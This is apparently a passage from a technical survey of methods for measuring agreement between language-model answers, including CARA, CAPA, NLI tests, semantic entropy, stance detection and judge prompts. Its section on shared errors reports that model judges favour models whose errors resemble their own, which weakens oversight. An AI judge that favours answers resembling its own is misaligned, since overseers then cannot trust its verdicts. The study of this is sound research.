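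Wang and Yang's measure, CARA, looks only at models that gave the same answer. It splits their reasoning into steps and scores each pair of steps:

alignment = −1 if an NLI model finds a contradiction, and the cosine otherwise

CARA then matches each step with the highest-scoring step in the other model's reasoning and averages the scores. Letting a contradiction override the cosine is a sensible way to handle reversed statements. However, by the paper's formula, a step counts as contradicted only if it contradicts every one of the other model's steps, because any step it didn't contradict would score higher. The contradictions among the three explanations of atropine could therefore go uncounted if each model also wrote that the patient's heartbeat was slow.

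Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B debate about 1,000 medical questions from two benchmarks. After one round of debate, the share of contradicted steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on one benchmark and from 14.4% to 5.4% on the other. The average cosine similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 and 0.769. They call this combination the consistency illusion, because the models contradict each other less while their reasoning becomes less alike.

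The evidence for this effect of debate is weaker than the atropine example suggests. The debate left about 15% of the questions without a majority answer, and CARA excludes these. Under Wang and Yang's worst-case assumption about these questions, the models that debated had a higher contradiction rate than models that voted without debating. The fall in cosine is small and could come from changes in wording. Three medically trained raters scored 50 pairs of explanations, and their ratings correlated with CARA at 0.26, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

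Low similarity between models' reasons isn't necessarily a problem. Wang and Yang examined the 50 least-aligned cases with correct answers on each of two benchmarks. On the first, the models used different but compatible reasoning in 23 cases and cited conflicting facts in 2. On the second, the counts were 18 and 1. The paper classes different but compatible reasoning as a severe failure, but two sound arguments for the same answer can be better evidence than one argument repeated.

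Wang and Yang also had each model cite a fact for every claim and take a position on the other models' claims. This raised the average cosine similarity to 0.91, while accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. It also revealed more conflicts, with contradictory facts in 12 and 15 of the 50 least-aligned cases. An evaluator who cares about the models' reasons should look for conflicts between specific claims rather than reward similar wording.

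### Agreement between models that share errors

If several models give the same answer for compatible reasons, the strength of that evidence still depends on whether their errors are independent. A common way to estimate this is to convert k models into an equivalent number of independent voters, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective voters = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and compared the results with the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the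 errors may be reasonable readings, because people disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

Debate can remove much of the models' initial independence. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models either debate or reconsider their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. On questions where the models had at first disagreed, three debating models were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three models working alone. In shorter debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than without communication, while accuracy was at most about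 one point higher than in a vote before the debate. The models were small, with 8 to 10 billion parameters, but the result is a good reason to record each model's answer before it reads the others'.

Simply counting how often two models agree doesn't reveal shared errors, because accurate models agree often anyway. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

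CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. For each question, it is the sum of p₁ × p₂ over the options, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to an option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with m options, it is:

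c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would, and higher if they share more errors.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and give their chosen option a probability of 1. Each model is right on 80. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. Error consistency, an older measure, depends only on whether both models are right or both are wrong, so it has the same value in the two cases below.

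| On the 10 questions both get wrong | c_obs | Error consistency | CAPA | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They choose the same wrong option | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 88% |
| They choose different wrong options | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 100% |

The last column matters most to an overseer, a person or program that decides whether to trust an answer. Each of these models alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they all agreed on would be right 98% of the time. If they always made the same errors, they would agree on every question and still be right only 80% of the time, so the overseer would learn nothing from their agreement.

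Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without reference answers, and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern and explained that a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

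An overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can look for contradictions, since a model that accepts both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts contradictions that several models share, but this method misses shared errors that are internally consistent.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors. Their data are from early 2025 and cover only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in current models or extends to free text. If the trend has continued, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that an answer is correct, just as people find it harder to check the answers themselves.

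## Using entailment models to test agreement

Natural language inference (NLI) models test for agreement more directly than similarity scores do, because they label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. A good NLI model labels two texts that contradict each other a contradiction, however many words they share. Its typical mistake is to miss agreement, because two texts that agree on the point at issue often don't entail each other.

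### From three labels to a test of agreement

Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis. A program joins them with a separator and gives them to the model together, so the model can compare "not be released" in one with "be released" in the other. The NLI model produces a number z for each label, and a standard formula turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

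P(label) = exp(z_label) / (exp(z_entailment) + exp(z_neutral) + exp(z_contradiction))

If the numbers were 0.5 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 4 for contradiction, contradiction would have a probability of 0.93.

Because entailment can hold in only one direction, the program runs the model twice, with each text as the premise once. It can then apply three rules:

- If each text entails the other, they are equivalent.
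- If the model finds a contradiction in either direction, they conflict.
- Otherwise, they are neither equivalent nor in conflict.

Logically, if one text contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. An entailment model can still label the pair differently when the order is reversed, so both orders are worth checking.

R and A contradict each other, so the test correctly finds a conflict. R and B are neutral on a strict reading, so the test finds neither equivalence nor conflict. This is better than ranking A above B, but it still misses that R and B agree about the release.

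The evaluator can fix this by writing the conclusion as a separate sentence, H: "The model should not be released now." R and B both entail H, and A contradicts it. With H as the hypothesis each time, differences in the reasons and details no longer matter. This works best for yes-or-no questions. If H were "The town had 1,200 residents", a text that gives 1,400 and one that gives 1,600 would both contradict H without agreeing with each other.

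Comparing whole texts can also produce false conflicts. Suppose two answers to "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" both name Charles Darwin, but one dates the book to 1859 and the other to 1860. The texts contradict each other about the date, even though they give the same answer to the question.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known use of two-way entailment is semantic entropy, one of the hallucination detectors compared earlier. The idea is that if a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, it is probably guessing. The method, from Kuhn and colleagues, has three steps:

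1. Ask the model the same question several times and record its answers.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and the first member of an existing group entail each other, add it to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where P(c) is the probability of group c.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The original version calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A later version uses the group's share of the answers, so it also works when the developer doesn't reveal those probabilities.

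Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 |
| It's Canberra | 2 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2 |
| Canberra is the capital | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 |
| It's Sydney | 1 |

Grouping by exact wording gives six groups and an entropy of 1.70. Grouping by meaning gives two groups, one of eight answers and one of two, and an entropy of 0.50. If the six wordings had named six different cities, the entropy by meaning would rise to 1.70, while the entropy by wording would stay the same. Only grouping by meaning distinguishes a model that changes its answer from one that just rephrases it.

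The input to the NLI model has to include the question, because "Canberra" on its own isn't a statement and can't entail anything. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of both answers before comparing them. They used DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, in a version further trained on MNLI, a large collection of labeled sentence pairs. They checked 300 of its decisions by hand on each of two datasets and found that 92.7% were right for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA, which has questions about a given passage. When they raised the temperature, which makes the wording of generated answers more random, many answers became nonsensical and the NLI model's accuracy fell to 61% in a sample of 100.

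On TriviaQA, ten answers formed an average of 1.89 groups when the model's main answer was correct and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of groups alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy, though both figures depend on the disputed ROUGE-L rule for marking answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ran a larger test on five question sets with six models, using GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the exact wording and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. For these sentence-length answers, they replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, prompted to reply with one of the three NLI labels, because GPT-3.5's decisions agreed well with the decisions of human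 raters.

Two-way entailment is a strict test of agreement. In one example, a model was asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers into different groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

Semantic entropy measures whether a model's answers to the same question agree with each other, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues say it detects only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

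### Longer texts

Two long texts rarely entail each other, because each usually contains something the other leaves out. NLI models are also trained mostly on pairs of sentences. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that standard NLI models do poorly at detecting inconsistencies between long documents and their summaries.

Laban and colleagues' own solution, SummaC, came out in 2022. It splits the document and the summary into sentences and scores every pair. In its simplest version, each summary sentence keeps the score of the document sentence that best supports it, and the final score is the average over the n summary sentences:

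score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(document sentence i entails summary sentence j)

The average can hide a serious error. If four of five summary sentences score 0.95 and the fifth reverses a finding and scores 0.02, the average is still 0.76. Reporting the lowest score as well would expose the error. Splitting the document into sentences can also separate facts that belong together. If a document says "She joined in 2019" and, in the next sentence, "She left two years later", neither sentence alone entails "She left in 2021". AlignScore, from 2023, reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with longer chunks of the document. Its developers also trained it on both NLI and related tasks, such as fact-checking and paraphrase detection.

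*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) splits the premise into individual facts. In one example, the premise is a short history of the *Ottawa Sun* newspaper, which a Toronto publisher bought in 1988, and the hypothesis says that the purchase took place in the late nineties. Most of the facts have no bearing on the hypothesis, but the one about the purchase contradicts it. Under the rules the paper builds on, the whole pair is a contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis, an entailment if at least one fact entails it and none contradicts it, and neutral otherwise. The system also checks that this label matches the model's judgment of the full premise. It marks the facts directly in the text, whereas a language model asked to list them may invent some.

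How to combine the labels depends on which text the program splits. One part of a split premise can be enough to support the hypothesis, but if the program splits the hypothesis, such as a summary being checked against a document, the document must support every claim in it.

Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to longer texts and tested it on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues attribute most of its errors to badly targeted questions.

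The biography experiment went back to DeBERTa and used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can also group answers that conflict. If "1998" starts a group and the program compares new answers only with it, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" will join. Comparing each new answer with every member of the group would prevent this.

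### Grading answers with an NLI model

Grading needs entailment in only one direction, from the answer to the reference. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested whether an ordinary NLI model can check for this as well as a large language model can. In one of their examples, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were of the same nationality. The reference is "yes", and a model answered that both "are of the same nationality". The answer shares no words with the reference, but together with the question, it entails "yes".

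They used a DeBERTa model trained on 33 datasets, with the question and the answer as the premise and the question and the reference as the hypothesis. They then added a simple word match, which is 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The two are combined as follows:

z = w₁ × P(entailment) + w₂ × word match

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An answer counts as correct if P(correct) is above 0.5. Balamurali and Cheng fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ using 5,000 questions from HotpotQA. (The formula as printed can't give a value below 0.5 if both weights are positive, so the fitted version presumably also subtracts a constant.)

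To test the method, they collected 3,000 answers from several language models to 600 questions from five datasets. Three people judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the majority, along with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for a grader whose decisions are unrelated to the human ones and 1 for perfect agreement.

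| Grader | Agreement with people | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.5 | 28.6% | 0.06 |
| BERTScore, cut-off 0.5 | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 0.00 |
| BEM, a classifier trained for answer equivalence | 82.3% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 0.64 |
| NLI model | 83.6% | 0.65 |
| NLI model and word match | 84.5% | 0.66 |

The paper's abstract says that the combined method matches GPT-4o's accuracy of 89.9%, but the figures given here come from its results. They also imply that people accepted about 73% of the answers, so a grader that accepted everything would agree with them 73% of the time. The NLI model's 83.6% is a moderate improvement on that baseline. The cut-off of 0.5 exaggerates the model's advantage over ROUGE-L because it is far too strict for full-sentence answers.

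The tie was with a 2024 model, GPT-4o, which had to reply with a 1 or a 0 without reasoning first. The same restriction made Llama's verdicts useless. Newer judges that can reason before answering would probably do better. Results also varied by subject, with the better graders agreeing with people on more than 90% of answers to SQuAD questions but only 65% to 74% of answers to medical exam questions.

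The main attraction of the NLI model is its low cost. Balamurali and Cheng compared the graders by number of parameters, assuming about 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, while the DeBERTa model has fewer than half a billion. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to price or speed, but the DeBERTa model is small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card. The word match takes almost no computation and adds about one percentage point. Like ROUGE-L recall, it counts a denial that contains the reference as a match, and a search for "no" will also find it inside "know". The NLI score can outweigh such false matches, but only if w₂ is not too large.

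### Shortcuts based on shared words and negation

An NLI model can score well on a standard test without comparing what the two texts assert. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis, as with "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it doesn't, as with "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

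The four models tested on HANS had all done well on MNLI. They were nearly always right on the half of HANS where the answer was entailment, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the other half, where guessing would get 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% when the subject and object were swapped. An evaluator who used such a model to compare "Model X beat model Y" with "Model Y beat model X" would have wrongly concluded that the two sentences agree.

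The training data explain much of this. Among the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 labeled entailment and only 261 labeled something else. In 133 of the 261, the premise had a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction.

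Both shortcuts apply to R and A. Every word of A appears in R, which suggests entailment, but only R has "not", which suggests contradiction. An older model may therefore label the pair correctly without comparing the recommendations.

Negation in the hypothesis is another misleading cue. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction in the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that the phrase "nobody is" appeared only in pairs labeled as contradictions. It suggests that the hypothesis writers often negated the premise because that was easy. A model that relies on this cue could label "The model should be held back because the safety tests failed" as contradicting R, because R contains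 "not", even though the two sentences agree.

These problems persist in models trained the old way. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model trained on MNLI scored 84.6% on the MNLI test, but 9.5% on HANS pairs in which the sentences share words but one doesn't entail the other, excluding pairs that fit a narrower pattern. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between training runs. The DeBERTa model that Balamurali and Cheng used may do better, because its training data included pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models.

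Newer language models can handle simple negation well, though not all of them do. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested seven open models of modest size on sentences such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". They describe the correct answer with a short formula:

r = m × p₁ × p₂

Here m is 1 if the sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't, and each p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product of m and the two p values is r. The second sentence is true if r is 1, false if r is −1 and undetermined if r is 0. For R and A, r is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1.

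Qwen3-8B was almost perfect when the events matched, and it was right 98.9% of the time when one of three sentences was relevant. Doan and colleagues also took the part of the model's internal state that seemed to carry the sign of the second sentence and replaced it with the same part from another example. In each control test, at least 88% of the model's answers then matched the formula's prediction, which suggests that the model uses something like this calculation.

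Only three of the seven models scored above 85% on every test. The other four scored below 60% when the events did not match. A comparison tool with that weakness could report agreement or conflict between texts about different things. The test sentences were also very simple, with one event each and negation always stated explicitly.

Larger models have trouble with negation in some other tasks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that when a prompt was negated, models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, and often repeated an answer that the negation had ruled out. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were among these models. But they had to produce a new answer, whereas an NLI model only has to compare two existing answers. The result is therefore a reason to test negation, but not evidence that current models fail at NLI.

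Specialised NLI models also tend to miss what a text implies without stating it. For example, "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he did something more unusual than pressing the brake. *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) tested 188 pairs based on such implications, and DeBERTa-v3-large labeled every one neutral. Neutral is a defensible label under a strict definition of entailment. But people often give verdicts indirectly, and an evaluator who wants to count those needs a looser definition.

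### Correct answers of different lengths

Hoche and colleagues argue that semantic entropy requires a measure of whether two answers to a question give the same fact, and that neither embeddings nor NLI models provide one. They tested the usual methods on pairs of answers chosen to expose the methods' weaknesses, then trained an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, to do better. The table gives average scores on a scale where 1 should mean the same answer. Each row has 1,000 pairs except the second, which has 491.

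| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Usual method | Its score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| A correct and an incorrect answer with the same last four words | No | The language model's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| The shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| A correct sentence and the bare reference | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

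In the first kind, for example, one answer says Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and the other says Alfred Wallace did. In the third, one answer might be just "Charles Darwin" and the other a full sentence that adds the year.

Hoche and colleagues explain the NLI model's score of 0.29 by pointing out that a short answer can't entail the extra details in a long one, but that can account for only part of the low score. The score averages the probability of entailment in both directions, so if the long answer reliably entailed the short one, the score would be about 0.5 even if the short answer never entailed the long one. A score of 0.29 means the probability that the long answer entails the short one can't have averaged more than 0.58. The model therefore also missed many entailments that do hold, perhaps because it was trained on complete sentences and a bare name isn't one.

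The low scores are compatible with the 92.7% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found for a similar model, because the two studies tested different kinds of pairs. Kuhn and colleagues checked typical answers, most of them short, while Hoche and colleagues deliberately paired the shortest correct answer with the longest. Mistakes on such pairs matter more when the model being evaluated can answer at any length. In the example about Australia, failing to match the three bare answers of "Canberra" with the five longer ones would raise the semantic entropy from 0.50 to 1.03, even though the answers hadn't changed.

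To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 3,160 questions ten times, and had another language model mark the answers against the references. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. From each, they drew a correct answer a, another correct answer p and an incorrect answer n, and put the question in front of all three. Training reduces this quantity:

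loss = max(0, cos(a, n) − cos(a, p) + 0.2)

The loss is 0 when the two correct answers are at least 0.2 closer to each other than to the incorrect one. All three answer the same question, so they share a topic and often much of their wording, and the encoder has to use the factual difference to tell them apart.

They then put the new encoder into seven existing methods for estimating uncertainty, leaving the rest of each method unchanged. They tested each method on 18 combinations of model and dataset, including questions about images. The new encoder improved 120 of the 126 results. The average AUROC for semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73. The best method with the new encoder reached 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best original method. The new encoder was also faster, taking about 0.03 seconds per question instead of 1.2, because it processes each of the 20 answers once instead of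 running a model on every pair.

The choice of incorrect answers mattered more than including the question. The best method had an AUROC of 0.759 with incorrect answers from the same question, 0.705 with answers from other questions, and 0.650 with no contrasting answers, which is worse than the untrained encoder's 0.679. Removing the question lowered the AUROC only to 0.742.

The study is strong evidence that the comparison step limits these methods, but weaker evidence against entailment itself, because its NLI baseline was a single DeBERTa model trained on MNLI. Farquhar and colleagues preferred a prompted language model to judge entailment between sentence-length answers, and they asked for brief answers. Their average AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.79, though they used different models and questions.

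AUROC also tests the encoder only indirectly, because it measures how well a method predicts errors, not how well the encoder matches answers. The encoder was not trained on any pairs of matching wrong answers, so it could have learned to place correct-looking answers together. That would improve error prediction without making the encoder better at detecting agreement. Hoche and colleagues argue against this, citing two sentences that both name Madrid as the capital of France and score 0.98. A larger set of matching wrong answers would be a better test.

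The new encoder still produces a similarity score, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Hoche and colleagues used 0.5 for grouping answers. Their contradictory Darwin-style pairs averaged 0.45, and their pairs of a sentence and a bare reference averaged 0.57. These averages are so close to 0.5 that many individual pairs probably fall on the wrong side of it. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 improved the AUROC of one grouping method from 0.724 to 0.751, but it would also separate more short answers from long ones that agree with them.

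## Comparing stated positions and using language-model judges

Entailment models often label two texts neutral because their details differ, even when the texts agree on the point an evaluator cares about. Two other methods use a question to focus the comparison on that point. One reduces each text to its answer and compares the answers. The other gives a language model the question and both texts, and asks whether the texts agree.

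### Comparing labels instead of texts

The first method has three steps:

1. State a question with a limited set of answers, such as "Should the model be released now?"
2. Record each text's answer. If the texts end in a number or an option letter, an ordinary program can extract it, as stance entropy does for debating models. Otherwise, a person or a model labels each text as for, against or neither.
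3. Count the matching labels.

R and B oppose the release and A supports it, so R's position matches B's but not A's. Measured agreement also depends on whether we count texts or pairs. If 60 of 100 replies support a release and 40 oppose it, 60% of the replies hold the majority position, but only 52% of the possible pairs agree.

Stance detection labels texts as for, against or neither. Tone is not a reliable guide to stance, because people can express the same stance in a positive or negative tone. In an example from *Helping users discover perspectives* (2020), an opponent of legal abortion can either call legalization a terrible idea or call the existing ban a very good one. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) found that only about 35% of tweets in favor of a target had a positive tone. The association between tone and stance was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

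*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 Chinese conversations. In the conversations, the model had to label the stance of the last message. The table shows how often each model chose the correct label.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations | Cost of the English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% | $3.90 |
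| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% | $4.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% | $0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% | $0.10 |
| Jev, built to choose among fixed options | 78.1% | 58.4% | $0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each task | 79.3% | 61.0% | Not reported |

The four general-purpose models had to answer without reasoning first, so they may do better if allowed to reason. Very different models scored within five points of one another on the English texts, so some of the remaining errors may be on texts whose correct label is debatable.

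GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the conversations, but it confused for and against in only 35 of them. In the rest, it missed a stance or found one in a text labeled neutral. Jev confused for and against 373 times, so a cheap model that does well on single texts can still be a poor choice for conversations.

An error in either of two labels can make a comparison between them wrong. If each label is right 78.5% of the time and the errors are independent, both labels are right for only 62% of pairs.

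### What a stance label leaves out

A stance label needs a target. R opposes releasing the model, but its author probably supports safety testing. Stance is harder to classify when the target is a whole claim than when it is a name or topic. On the conversations, GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three labels) of 70.7 for claims and 78.0 for noun phrases. Li and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions. For example, someone who wants the model released supports the claim "The release should not be delayed", but a classifier can easily label them as against it.

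Conditional and mixed positions don't fit the three labels either. "Release it, but only to vetted researchers" is neither simply for nor against release. The instructions that Li and colleagues used put both ambiguous and unrelated texts under neutral. If an evaluator counts two neutral labels as a match, a qualified proposal would count as agreeing with a text about something else. A separate label for conditional support would prevent this, as would splitting the question, for example by asking separately about release to researchers and release to the public.

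Indirect statements are also hard to judge. *STANCY* (2019) gives two examples about the claim "Chess must be at the Olympics". "Chess is currently not an Olympic sport, but it should be" contains a negation but supports the claim. "Olympic sports are supposed to be physical" opposes it, but a reader has to know how chess is played to see this.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, measured how such difficulties affect stance detection. They had a language model rate each text from 0 to 4 on seven difficulties, such as an unnamed target, a shifted topic, irony or a need for background knowledge. With d for the ratings, the index is:

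SICI = 0.65 × mean(d)/4 + 0.35 × max(d)/4

The second term ensures that one severe difficulty counts even if the other six are absent. GPT-4o-mini chose the right label for 85.8% of tweets with an index between 0.1 and 0.2, but only 38.3% of those between 0.7 and 0.8. When it mislabeled easier tweets, it tended to find opposition where there was none. Above 0.8, it answered "none" 75% of the time, often missing a stance that the author had only implied.

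Niu and Zhang tried 15 remedies on the hardest tweets, including worked examples, retrieved background information and debate between models. Most replaced one kind of error with the other. All the models they tested are now old, and newer ones may infer more. The index also describes groups of texts better than single ones, since it correlated only weakly (−0.24) with whether an individual label was right.

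Same-side classification is the task of deciding whether two arguments about a topic support the same side, without labeling either one as for or against. In principle, a classifier could therefore work on topics it has never seen. *Same Side Stance Classification Task* (2020) describes two tests that use arguments from four debate websites. In the first, the training and test arguments are both about abortion and gay marriage. In the second, the classifier is trained on about 61,000 pairs of arguments about abortion and tested on other topics.

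The second test is more informative because topic words can reveal which side an argument is on. A classifier trained on abortion debates could learn that "unborn child" usually appears on one side and "bodily autonomy" on the other. It would then do well on new arguments about abortion without comparing what they claim. But it would fail when a writer used the other side's vocabulary, and these word associations would be useless on a topic like nuclear power.

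Plenz and colleagues tested their own agreement and disagreement scores on 326,836 pairs of arguments from five topics. The disagreement scores were better than the agreement scores at predicting whether two arguments were on the same side. This may be because people on the same side often give unrelated reasons, so a lack of visible agreement is only weak evidence that two arguments are on opposite sides.

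### Tracking a position through a debate

A single label can't show how a position changes during a discussion. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that gives a debating agent a numerical stance on one stated proposition, from −1 (against) to 1 (for). A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments and marks each one as for or against. Each argument also gets a strength between 0 and 1. The stance S is then:

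L = Σ pᵢ × ln(1 + sᵢγᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here p is 1 for an argument in favor and −1 for one against, and s is the argument's strength. The researcher sets one value of γ for the arguments the agent starts with, which controls how firmly it holds its initial view, and another for those it hears later, which controls how readily it responds to them.

Suppose an agent starts with one argument for a release, with a strength of 0.8 and a γ of 0.5, so its stance is 0.17. It then hears an argument against it, with a strength of 0.9. The stance falls to −0.15 if γ for new arguments is 1, but only to 0.09 if it is 0.2.

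The system also uses cosine similarity to avoid counting a repeated argument twice, but it compares a new argument's embedding only with those of stored arguments on the same side. A near copy with the opposite meaning is on the other side, so it isn't mistaken for a repeat. This depends on the for-or-against labels being correct, and 96.9% of them were in a test on clean single arguments.

A separate language model rated the stance of texts that the agents wrote, and its ratings correlated with the assigned stances at 0.96. The agents' texts therefore reflect the stances they are given. But a formula calculates those stances, so the correlation doesn't show what the agents would have concluded by themselves.

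The formula predicted people's opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. For 2,495 participants in online discussions, its typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.489 for that assumption. More than half of the participants did not change their opinion.

Yang and colleagues point out that a single number can't represent partial agreement, distrust of a speaker or a trade-off between values. Two agents that each have a stance of 0.3 might both want a release but under incompatible conditions, and finding that out requires comparing what they wrote.

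### A prompt for comparing two texts

A language-model judge can make that comparison directly, but "Are these texts similar?" is a poor question to ask it, because the judge then has to guess which kind of similarity matters. The following prompt states the question and defines each label:

> Question: [question]
>
> Text 1: [first text]
>
> Text 2: [second text]
>
> First, write each text's answer to the question in one sentence, or "none" if it gives no answer. Count only what the text itself asserts, not views it merely reports or rejects.
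>
> Then choose one label. Ignore tone, length and style, and do not treat a shared topic or vocabulary as agreement.
>
> SAME: both texts give the same answer, even if their wording or reasons differ.
>
> OPPOSITE: the texts give answers that cannot both be right.
>
> PARTLY: the answers agree on part of the question or under some conditions, but not otherwise.
>
> NO POSITION: at least one text does not answer the question.
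>
> Finally, copy word for word the passage in each text that shows its answer.

If the question is "Should the model be released now?", the correct label is OPPOSITE for R and A, and SAME for R and B. PARTLY is for conditional positions, and NO POSITION keeps refusals and off-topic replies from being counted as disagreements. If a text doesn't answer the question, the judge should say that there is no passage to copy. An ordinary program can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted passage occurs in the text, but it can't check whether the judge understood a real one.

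The prompt deliberately excludes reasons from the comparison. An evaluator who wants to compare reasons should ask about them separately, as *Argument Collapse* (2026) does in its instructions for comparing points from essays on the same debate question. Under those instructions, whether two points overlap doesn't depend on whether the essays reach similar conclusions, and sharing a word like "fairness" isn't enough to make them overlap. The judge may call two points equivalent only if merging them would lose nothing of substance, and there are weaker labels for points that share a general idea but differ in the specifics.

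### How well judges match people

Judges do best on short answers with a reference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions in their own words, then gave another model the question, the answer and the reference, and asked it whether the answer matched the reference. They measured the judge's agreement with the correct grades using Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

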